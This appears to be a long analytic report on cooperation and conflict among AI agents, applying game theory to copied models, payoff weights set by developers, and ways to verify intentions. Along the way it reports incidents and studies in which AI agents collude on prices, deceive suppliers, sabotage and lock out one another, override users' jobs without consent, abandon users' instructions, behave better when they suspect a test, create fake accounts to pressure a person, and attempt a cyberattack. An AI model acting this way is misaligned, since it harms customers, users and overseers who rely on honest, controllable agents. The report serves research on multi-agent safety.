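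Two agents tend to act alike when they have the same underlying model, the same software around it and the same information in their context. Randomness in how models generate text makes such agents act differently only when the model has a fair chance of choosing more than one action. If a model defects 99% of the time in some situation, nearly all of its copies in that situation will defect. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different histories and won't all run the same model.

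Whether agents decide separately affects their chance of passing a tipping point. Suppose 100 agents play a stag hunt that tips at 50%, and tests across many situations show that each agent cooperates 60% of the time. If the agents decide separately, there is a 97% chance that more than half will cooperate. If they all make the same choice, the chance is only 60%.

Partial dependence can be almost as damaging. Suppose each agent follows a shared decision with probability q and otherwise decides for itself. The correlation between any two agents is then q², and the average behaviour of N agents is as unpredictable as that of

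N / (1 + (N − 1)q²)

independent agents. The branch names suggest a q of about 0.6, because 18 of 30 agents made the common choice. At that value, 100 agents are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and adding more copies can never raise the figure above 2.8. In the stag hunt, about 84% of agents cooperate when the shared decision is to cooperate and about 24% when it is to defect. The chance of passing the tipping point is therefore still about 60%. Naming a branch is very different from choosing to cooperate, so this value of q is only an illustration.

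Correlation can also help cooperation. If each agent cooperates 40% of the time, separate agents pass the tipping point less than 2% of the time, but agents with a q of 0.6 pass it about 40% of the time.

The network threshold changes because copies that switch together act as one player. Twenty separate agents with four neighbours each have a b/c threshold of 6. Suppose instead that five developers each run four of the agents, and each copy deals with one agent from every other developer. If developers imitate one another and always switch all their copies at once, there are in effect only five players with four neighbours each. N (5) is then below 2k (8), so no b/c is high enough to favour cooperation.

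The result is different if copies mostly deal with each other. Suppose a developer has four copies, and each deals with the other three and with one outsider that defects. Switching all four from defection to cooperation changes each copy's payoff by 3(b − c) − c, which is positive when b/c is above 4/3. Above that ratio, a developer that cares about its copies' combined payoff would gain by making them cooperate, even if no agent imitates another. It would gain even more if they cooperated only with one another.

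Researchers can measure the correlation by putting pairs of copies in many situations that the deployment is likely to produce. If agents cooperate in a share p of cases, two independent agents would make the same choice with probability m₀ = p² + (1 − p)². If the pairs match with probability m, the correlation is (m − m₀)/(1 − m₀). For example, if p is 0.6, independent agents would match 52% of the time. If the pairs match 80% of the time, the correlation is 0.58, and 100 copies are equivalent to 1.7 independent agents.

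Adding copies to a test therefore provides little information about how much results would vary between runs. Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run of 20 agents as one observation because agents in the same run inherited similar instructions. Telling agents to randomise their choices can make them more independent, but random switching also breaks up clusters of cooperators. Using different models or giving agents different information may avoid that problem, if it does make their decisions less alike.

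## Establishing who sets the agents' payoffs

For AI agents, the theory's single "payoff" splits into three quantities, often under the control of different people:

| Quantity | Example for an agent that buys supplies | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Material payoff | What the client saves | The market, contracts and the law |
| Training reward | Scores on practice tasks, some of them perhaps against other agents | The company that trains the model |
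| Goal in the instructions | "Get the lowest price you can" | The company that deploys the agent, or its user |

An agent instructed to share supplier quotes may keep sharing them even if a neighbour saves twice as much by withholding its own. The neighbour's higher savings matter only if the agent's training or instructions make it act on them, or if someone replaces the agent because of them.

### The same game after different training

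Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, shows how much training can matter when the game stays the same. In a simulation, a model runs a vending machine for a year and tries to make as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can message one another.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. According to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anthropic attributed such behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and left that training out for Opus 4.8. Anderson's claim that the behaviour then disappeared is true of the lying but not of the cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*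 (2026) reports that the new model still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it agreed on prices with its competitors and then raised its own by about 34% on its main drinks.

Opus 4.8 also earned less. It lost to Opus 4.7 in the Arena and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. The missing training may not explain all of this, because Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning, and the two releases differ in many other ways. Still, Anthropic chose to remove Opus 4.7's behaviour, which a process that only copied the highest earner would have kept.

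In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back toward the earlier models. By September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion by any of the three models in its title, but all three deceived their suppliers. A measurement of how cooperative an agent is may therefore be outdated once its developer releases the next version.

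### Giving weight to a partner's payoff

The simplest model of a developer's choice has one number. Suppose an agent values its partner's material payoff at a times its own, the kind of assumption that *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* makes. In a one-off donation game, cooperating is then worth ab − c to the agent, so it cooperates when

a > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the weight a must exceed one third for the agent to cooperate. At a = 0.5, cooperating is worth 0.5 to the agent, and at a = 0.2 it is worth −0.4. This condition doesn't depend on the partner's choice, so an agent with a high enough weight also cooperates with defectors.

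The number of neighbours doesn't matter either, because each one adds the same ab − c. Agents with a weight of 0.5 cooperate whenever b/c exceeds 2, whereas on a large network of players who copy their neighbours, cooperation requires b/c to exceed 4 if everyone has four neighbours.

A developer that raises its agents' weight from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore gets cooperation without cooperators converting any defectors, and can end it just as quickly by lowering the weight.

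In other games, the weight changes all four payoffs. R becomes R(1 + a), P becomes P(1 + a), S becomes S + aT and T becomes T + aS. The purchasing agents with R = 5, S = 0, T = 4.5 and P = 1 had a tipping point of 67%. A weight of 0.1 lowers it to 39%, and above 0.29 sharing is always the better choice. These results apply if the agents choose by their weighted payoffs. If users instead replace agents according to how much they save, the tipping point stays at 67%, because the weight does not change anyone's savings.

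A training reward can imply a weight that nobody deliberately chose:

| What training rewards, with two agents | Implied weight | In a one-off donation game |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own result | 0 | Defects |
| The two agents' combined result | 1 | Cooperates whenever b is larger than c |
| The agent's own result minus its partner's | −1 | Defects, and would pay to make its partner worse off |

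Each kind of reward has risks. Anderson warns that rewarding agents for their share of a group's work could lead them to free-ride and claim undeserved credit, and that competitive training could make them exploit others. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to other agents. Anderson connects this deference to an incident in which OpenAI's agents jointly attacked another company, Hugging Face.

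The table describes the reward, but a trained agent may behave differently outside training. To estimate the weight the agent actually gives the recipient's payoff, an experimenter could offer it one-off donation games with b = 3 and costs from 0.1 to 2.9. If it stops cooperating when the cost reaches 1.2, its weight is about 0.4. With b = 6, it should then stop at a cost of about 2.4. Some agents may have no stable weight, since most of the models Huynh and colleagues tested barely responded to the stakes.

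### The developers' own dilemma

Suppose two developers each choose a weight of either 0.5 or 0 for their agents, which then play the donation game. Choosing 0.5 amounts to cooperating and choosing 0 to defecting, so the developers are now the players in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, and their clients earn its payoffs.

The economists Güth and Yaari (1992), in *Explaining Reciprocal Behavior in Simple Strategic Games*, modelled players who act on their preferences while their material success determines which preferences spread. The same structure fits a market where agents act on their developers' settings and users adopt the agents that earn the most.

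Selfish settings earn more when other agents can't see them. If everyone else's agents have a weight of 0.5, a developer that secretly switches to 0 raises its clients' earnings from 2 to 3, because the other agents can't respond to a change they don't see. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) shows that when players cannot see one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that no player could earn more by changing only its own action. In the one-off donation game, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect.

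An agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 would keep helping a partner that is openly selfish, so settings must be conditional as well as visible. For example, an agent could have a weight of 0.5 towards agents with the same setting and 0 towards all others. Two such agents earn 2 each, but when one meets a selfish agent, both earn 0. If checking a partner's setting reduces an agent's payoff by 0.1, conditional agents earn 2x − 0.1 on average, where x is their share of the population. They do better than selfish agents, which earn 0, once x exceeds 5%, so the developers are in a stag hunt with a low tipping point.

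Dekel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for games in general. When players can see one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that players could not all get a higher payoff by switching to some other shared behaviour. Otherwise, a few newcomers could recognise one another, adopt the better behaviour among themselves and treat everyone else as the existing players do.

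Visible settings can also make developers worse off. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) found this effect in a model of company owners who choose how to reward their managers. Suppose two companies sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 30 minus the total number sold. If both managers maximise profit, each company sells 10 units and earns 100. If one owner openly rewards its manager for sales as well, the most profitable such reward leads that manager to sell 15 units. The rival then cuts back to 7.5, so the first company earns 112.5 and the second 56.25. But if both owners do this, each company sells 12 units and earns 72.

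In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners could reward managers only for profits and sales. They could not make an instruction to hold back depend on whether the rival's manager had the same instruction. Visible settings are therefore most promising for cooperation when developers can also make them conditional on each other's settings, and when others have good reason to trust that the settings they see are real. The type of competition also matters. Fershtman and Judd found that when companies with different products compete on price, owners gain by making their managers less aggressive.

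A network is unlikely to help the developers cooperate. If four of them all deal with and imitate one another, then N = 4 and k = 3, and no value of b/c favours cooperation under the finite-population formula. A cooperating developer gives up 3c to give each of its three rivals b, so its payoff is always b + 3c lower than a defecting developer's, or 6 lower when b = 3 and c = 1. A developer that judged itself only against its rivals could even get ahead by giving up 1 per rival, 3 in total, to make each of them lose more than 3.

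### Repeated dealings, contracts and law

Developers can think ahead, however, and they usually expect to deal with one another again. Suppose their agents deal every day, w is the chance that the dealings continue for another day, and the others need L days to notice a defecting developer and stop cooperating with it. A cooperating developer earns b − c per day from each of the others. A defecting one earns b per day for L days and nothing afterwards. Cooperating pays more if

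wᴸ > c/b.

With b = 3, c = 1 and a 1% chance each day that the dealings end, the others have up to 109 days to respond. With a 5% chance, they have up to 21 days. A developer can change its agents' instructions within minutes, so most of the delay would come from noticing the defection and working out who was responsible. If agents sometimes defect by mistake, the others also need enough observations to distinguish a changed setting from a run of errors.

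A contract can work even if the developers will never deal again. Suppose they agree on a fine f for each defection, and an auditor detects a share q of defections. Defecting saves c and costs qf on average, so cooperating pays more when qf is larger than c. If the auditor catches one defection in five and c = 1, the fine must be above 5. The contract has to define defection as an action that appears in the agents' logs, and someone must be able to collect the fine.

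The law can have a similar effect when defecting means harming someone, not just failing to help. If an agent saves c by causing a loss of b to its partner's client, and its developer must compensate a share s of that loss, defecting is unprofitable when s exceeds c/b. This is the weight model with s as the weight, set by a court. If only half of all cases led to compensation, s would have to be twice as high.

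Rules may also influence agents directly. In one Vending-Bench run, Opus 4.8 decided not to raise prices together with a competitor because this was "risky and probably against the rules". In another, it colluded after reasoning that the simulation did not forbid it. Andon Labs concluded that Opus 4.8's refusals came from fear of the consequences, whereas older Claude models had often cited ethics. If so, its good behaviour may depend on whether it expects to be checked.

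### When users want incompatible things

Agents can end up in conflict even if no developer intended it. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one shared program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The agents did not know about one another at first. Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and tried to shut one another out. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked out the others or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some, one agent first won by force and then reversed its actions.

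The three agents in each run had the same model and training, so their conflicting instructions started the fight. The difference in behavior between models must come from the models themselves, because all of them had the same task. Greater ability alone did not prevent sabotage, since the more capable Mythos models often locked out the other agents before making peace.

The situation resembles a snowdrift game more than a donation game. Each agent does best if it carries on while the others give way, and all of them do badly if none gives way. Adding an agent that always gives way would end some conflicts, but its user would never get what they asked for.

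Truces raise the same problem. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest over which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but were likely to favour Rust. In many other truces, across the models, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which left the decision to the people affected. An agent that makes peace with others may not be serving its user, so its developer has to decide which disputes it may settle by itself.

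### One agent for each user or one for everyone

An agent that serves several people equally gives each person's payoff the same weight, so a = 1. If selfish weights were the main cause of poor results among agents, one such agent should do better than a team of agents that each serve one user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares the two in 77 scenarios, in which users shared a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a software project, a clinic's calendar or a group order. The agents in a team could message one another.

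| Situation and measure | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue, share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

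In the group orders, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Selfishness doesn't seem to explain most of this gap. In the computing task, selfish agents would have tried to use the budget for their own users, but the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message was in its context (the text it works from) only 47–67% of the time. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages, which changed what the agent knew but not its goals, fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 orders, compared with 46% for simply rerunning them.

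In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients on the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish booking before ending the call. The success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%, even though each patient still had a separate agent.

In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it. The interference counts are less certain than the scores because an AI model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

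A poor group result is weak evidence that the agents were set to be selfish. Before a developer raises the weight its agents give to others, it should check whether the agents read their messages, know what the other users need and understand who is responsible for acting.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

Cooperation among sellers can harm their customers, as in the simulated market that Baronchelli describes. In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, with each agent maximising its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

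These agents were not instructed to value their rivals' profits. In a repeated game, selfish sellers can keep prices high because each expects the others to respond if it undercuts them. A developer therefore can't rule out this kind of cooperation by setting the weight on rivals' profits to zero.

To see the harm, suppose the wholesale price is 10 and 100 customers value the product at amounts spread evenly between 10 and 20. If competition keeps the price close to 10, almost everyone buys, and the customers gain about 500 in total. If the sellers hold the price at 15, only half of the customers buy, and the customers' total gain falls by 375 to 125, while the sellers make 250.

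The weight model needs another term for such cases. If each act of cooperation costs outsiders h, it is worthwhile overall only when b − c is larger than h. An agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of a and outsiders' losses a weight of g cooperates when

ab > c + gh.

With b = 3, c = 1 and h = 4, each act of cooperation causes a net loss of 2. An agent with a = 0.5 still cooperates if g is below one eighth. A setting that makes purchasing agents share useful information could therefore make selling agents protect one another's profits if it leaves out the customers.

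The problem also arises outside pricing. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes simulated consulting and software teams whose solutions were more effective but less ethical than those of a single agent. Many countries ban agreements between rivals to fix prices, which can deter some collusion. But the agents in the pricing experiment only needed to match their competitors' public prices, which is much harder to prosecute when there is no agreement.

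Anyone planning to add cooperative agents to a population should therefore estimate h as well as b and c. If h is larger than b − c, they should try to prevent the agents from cooperating. In a market, they could do this by adding a committed defector, a seller that always undercuts the others.

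## Testing whether cooperative intentions can be verified

In the basic network models, players don't need to know anything about each other's intentions. But an agent that chooses its partners, or helps only those it believes are cooperators, has to predict how a partner will behave before interacting with it.

An agent's intention here means what it would do in the situation that matters, whether or not anyone has seen it there. Its past actions are good evidence of this when the next decision resembles them, but poor evidence when the next decision is of a rare kind with much higher stakes. Suppose a purchasing agent gains 2 from each ordinary deal with a partner, but each deal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a large contract, on which the partner would defect and cost the agent 5,000. The agent loses about 3 per deal on average. Yet there is a 61% chance that the first 500 deals include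 no large contract, in which case the partner's record is perfect.

### How accurate recognition has to be

A simple model shows how many mistakes conditional cooperators can afford. Players meet at random in pairs and play the donation game once. Some are defectors, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who try to help only one another. They help a fellow conditional cooperator with probability p and help a defector by mistake with probability q. If conditional cooperators make up a share x of the population, the average payoffs are:

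- Conditional cooperator: xp(b − c) − (1 − x)qc
- Defector: xqb

Conditional cooperators earn more when

x > qc / ((p − q)(b − c)).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the thresholds are:

| Chance of helping a fellow cooperator (p) | Chance of helping a defector (q) | Share of conditional cooperators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | No share is enough |
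| 0.6 | 0.05 | 4.5% |

A threshold exists only if q/p is below 1 − c/b, which is two thirds in this example. The reciprocators in repeated games are a special case with p = 1 and q = 1 − w, because they help a defector only in the first round.

Trusting defectors raises the threshold more than failing to recognize cooperators does. Raising q, the chance of trusting a defector, from 0.05 to 0.2 makes the threshold almost five times as high, while lowering p, the chance of recognizing a cooperator, from 0.95 to 0.6 barely raises it. But failing to recognize cooperators lowers payoffs once cooperation is established. In a population of only conditional cooperators, each earns 1.9 per meeting when p is 0.95 and 1.2 when p is 0.6.

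The model assumes random meetings. If conditional cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance, as they might in a network cluster, a smaller share of them could be enough. The model also assumes that p and q stay constant, which is less safe. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so a disguise that fools one copy will probably fool the others, and q could quickly rise from 0.05 to nearly 1.

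People can be poor at this kind of recognition. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) had students who didn't know each other talk in groups of three, then play an unannounced Prisoner's Dilemma and guess one another's choices. The students guessed no better than chance. At that accuracy p equals q, and no share of conditional cooperators is large enough.

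### Signals that defectors can copy

Cooperators could recognise one another by a signal. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), by the economist Arthur Robson, introduced the "secret handshake". A newcomer to a population stuck in a poor outcome sends a signal that nobody else uses, cooperates with anyone who sends the same signal, and treats everyone else as they treat each other.

In the stag hunt from the start of this report, two cooperators get 4 each and a defector always gets 2. The newcomers earn 2 from the existing players and 4 from one another, so they can spread however few they are. A defector gains nothing by copying the signal, because it still gets only 2.

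In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains by copying the signal that cooperators use to recognize each other. With b = 3 and c = 1, such an impostor earns 3 from each cooperator it fools, while the cooperators earn 2 from each other. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) adapts Robson's argument to this game, with a signal that slightly lowers the sender's payoff. Cooperators who use the signal replace the original defectors, and then impostors replace the cooperators. Finally, defectors who don't send the signal replace the impostors because they avoid the lower payoff, which returns the population to its original state.

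Biologists know this as the green-beard problem. In the original thought experiment, one gene gives people a green beard and makes them help others who have one. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) explains that the beard is a reliable sign because people without the gene cannot grow it. If another gene produced the beard without the helpfulness, its carriers would receive help and give none. Real examples can nevertheless exist. *A polychromatic ‘greenbeard’ locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* (Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues, 2017) reports a genetic region with many variants that predict which amoebae cooperate with each other. The variants affect how strongly proteins from different partners bind, so the recognition is part of the organisms' chemistry.

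Cooperators can also keep changing the signal. In *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, Traulsen and Nowak (2007) modelled players who carry a coloured tag and cooperate only with players of the same colour. Defectors eventually appear under any successful colour and ruin it, and some cooperators start again with another. Over the long run, cooperators are more common than defectors if

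b/c > 1 + 2u/v,

where u is the rate at which players change only their strategy and v is the rate at which they change both strategy and tag. If the two rates are equal, b/c must exceed 3. If u is five times v, it must exceed 11.

For AI agents, u could easily be much larger than v. A developer can turn a cooperative agent into a defector by editing its instructions, without changing its name, greeting or self-description. A label that any program can print therefore provides almost no evidence of cooperative intentions in a Prisoner's Dilemma, although it may be enough in a stag hunt.

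### Programs that read each other's code

Software allows recognition that is much harder to fake. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before it acts. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, even in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most P, which is less than R, so neither gains by switching. But the code must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a single comment, which doesn't change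 what the program does, would make the other program defect.

Later programs examine how a partner will behave instead of requiring identical code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) used mathematical logic to build programs that cooperate on this basis and never cooperate with a program that defects on them. One program of this type, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

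When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves the problem. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find that proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both copies cooperate. The copies find that proof as long as they search far enough.

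The outcome also depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) paired DupocBot with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. They proved that DupocBot defects and the mirror image cooperates, however long the two are allowed to search. The mirror image is exploited because it cooperates when it finds no proof.

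A program can also simulate its partner to predict its move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. The rest of the time, it simulates its partner and copies the result. Two such programs always cooperate, because each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright. Against a defector, the program cooperates only with probability ε. In the recognition model, an ε of 0.05 gives p = 1 and q = 0.05, so these programs would need to make up only 2.6% of the population. But with three players, each program has to simulate two others, and the number of simulations can grow without limit.

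Most agents will see only part of how their partners work. Duclaux and colleagues proved that partial information can be useless. If each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to its partner, the stable outcomes are those of the original game, provided players don't randomise between programs. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect. What a partner reveals therefore helps only if the partner couldn't reveal the same thing and act differently. In their experiments with a range of programs, more transparency increased both how much cooperation could be stable and how much selection produced. They also warn that agents meant to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

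### Why a model's weights do not give this assurance

The programs in these proofs are a few lines long. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, but no one knows how to use them to prove that an agent will cooperate in a given situation.

A partner would also need to see more than the weights, because an agent's instructions, its tools and whatever it has read so far affect what it does. The partner would then need evidence that the files it inspected belong to the agent it is dealing with. Two agents could confirm that their files are identical, as Tennenholtz's programs do, but this would not show that they cooperate. In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that had all settled on the same strategy defected at the same moment.

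Researchers can read some of what happens inside a model. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed that the model had recognised tests without mentioning it. Such readings can be valuable evidence about an agent's intentions, but they have error rates like any other measurement, so an agent that relied on them would still need to know p and q.

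### Whether agents notice a lying source

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude models work out for themselves that a source is unreliable. In each episode, a model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about conditions it could not observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of these conditions, and one lied at a fixed rate. The instructions did not mention that a scout might be wrong. Because the reports overlapped, the model could identify the liar by noticing which scout the others contradicted.

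As the scout lied more often, the share of correct route decisions stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell as low as 62% for the Sonnet models. Newer models generally did better. This is good evidence that agents are learning to detect contradictions between reports. Judging intentions is harder, because a partner that is truthful until a large contract comes up produces no contradictions beforehand.

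Making agents more suspicious of everyone would reduce q in the recognition model, but it would probably reduce p as well. In another Anthropic test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The evidence they all shared favoured the worse option, while individual agents held facts that pointed to the better one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, compared with only 17–36% for groups of the other models, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Part of the problem was that agents gave too little weight to one member who disagreed.

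The scores in these tests measure the quality of decisions, so they can't be used as values for p and q. An experimenter could measure p and q directly by introducing an agent to partners whose behaviour is already known, including defectors told to pass as cooperators. If the agent helps none of 100 such defectors, q is probably below 3%. This bound holds only if the defectors differ from one another, since 100 copies telling the same story amount to little more than one trial.

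### Agents that suspect a test

Testing a partner directly has a further problem, which Duclaux and colleagues relate to their theorem. An agent that can tell tests from real dealings can behave well in the tests and do anything it likes elsewhere, so a test deters defection only if the agent can't tell the two apart.

Current models often consider whether they are being evaluated. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

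Models that suspect they are being tested may not change their behavior. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas agents that behave well only under observation would be expected to do better. Telling agents that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

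An informal experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), found a clearer effect in one recent model. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. Because the line mentioned behaviour, it may have revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence, which would fit Hsu and Arnesen's result. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single task.

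A marketplace that screens agents and admits only those with a cheating rate below 10% would accept Fable 5.2 if it tested with the labelled version of this task, but reject it if it tested with the unlabelled version.

It is also unclear how far test awareness affects Anthropic's own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The audit gives little indication whether those choices made the model look better or worse than it would be in real use.

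More realistic tests should help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses real conversations with an earlier model to test a new one. Tests of purchasing agents could similarly use logs of past deals. However, those logs contain few of the rare, high-stakes cases in which intentions matter most, so realistic tests of these cases are the hardest to build.

Asking an agent what it would do is a poor test of how it will act. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on people outside the test it was taking. In simulations of the incident, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. In Huynh and colleagues' study, the models' answers also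 poorly predicted how they played.

### Records of conduct

If intentions can't be verified, other arrangements may still make it safe to cooperate. The most familiar is a record of past behaviour. Kun, Boza and Scheuring (2010), in *Cooperators Unite! Assortative linking promotes cooperation particularly for medium sized associations*, simulated cooperators who could leave a partner that had defected and look for another. This often gave a lone cooperator a better chance of taking over than it had on a fixed network. When defectors could also leave other defectors, choosing new partners at random no longer helped cooperation, but it still benefited if players looked among the partners of those they already trusted.

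Even so, a defector that lost one partner could exploit another. If each agent keeps only its own records, a defector in a market of 200 agents can take 3 from every one of them, or 600 in total. With a shared record that everyone checks, it would take 3 from one agent, and the others would then refuse to deal with it.

An agent's record is weak evidence of how it will behave if it has changed since. Anthropic points out that agents can be copied or given a new purpose at will, and that they currently enter a market with no reputation to lose. A record should therefore include the model version and a way to tell whether the instructions have changed. It should also show the size of past deals, because 500 small deals reveal little about how an agent will handle a large contract.

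### Identity

Shared records work only if a defector can't return under a new name. If a new identity costs less than the payoff of 3 a defector gains from one deception, the defector can keep buying identities and defecting.

An account is weak evidence of who is using it. AISI (2026) reported that in the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. Anderson adds that some Mythos 5 agents used accounts that other agents had created. One agent can therefore appear to be several, and several agents can share one account and its reputation.

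Tying an agent to the person or company responsible for it is more useful, since they are harder to replace than the agent and have something to lose. But knowing who is responsible is not enough to predict how the agent will act. One company may also run thousands of agents with different instructions, so a good record earned by some could lead partners to trust the rest too readily.

### Deposits

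An agent can also hand over a deposit that it loses if it is caught defecting. With a deposit, unlike a fine, nobody has to pursue the defector for the money, because someone else already holds it. The deposit for a single deal has to be as large as the fine would be. If defecting saves 1 and an auditor catches one defection in five, the deposit must be more than 5.

That calculation covers one deal at a time. Fifty copies of an agent could defect in fifty deals at once, saving 50 in total and losing a shared deposit of 6. So the deposit also has to exceed the total the agent could save by defecting on all its open deals. If defecting on a single large contract saves 500, the deposit would have to be more than 2,500, which many honest users couldn't afford.

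Models of signalling suggest that a signal's cost alone is not enough to verify cooperative intentions. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), costly signals produced nearly complete cooperation in a stag hunt but only partial cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defectors continued to exploit cooperators. In *Shibboleth*, a simulation of players who imitate others' signals, the ability to recognise dishonest signals predicted the outcome better than the signals' cost did. A deposit has an advantage over an ordinary costly signal because honest agents get their money back, but it also depends on detecting defection. If the auditor catches only one defection in a hundred, the deposit for a single deal rises from 5 to 100.

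### Enforceable commitments

Agents can also make a binding commitment through a short program that both can read, even if the agents themselves are too complex to verify. For example, two purchasing agents could each send a supplier quote to a program that releases the quotes only when it has received both. Neither agent could then defect by taking the other's quote and withholding its own, whatever it intended.

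The program can enforce only what it can check. An agent might submit a quote that is out of date or invented, and the exchange would go ahead. The program can prevent this if it can confirm quotes with the supplier, but work such as advice or software design is much harder to check automatically. Both sides also have to trust whoever runs the program.

Agents sometimes keep commitments that nobody enforces. In the Mythos 5 agents' contests over programming languages, for example, the losers kept theirs. However, these agents were copies of one model, so this is weak evidence about how agents from competing developers would behave.

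## Choosing how many cooperative agents to add, and of what kind

The simplest agent to add to a population to increase cooperation is a committed cooperator, which helps everyone. A responsive agent, or conditional cooperator, helps only cooperators. How well each kind works depends mostly on whether the other players copy the added agents or only react to how the agents change the players' own payoffs.

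### The minimum share

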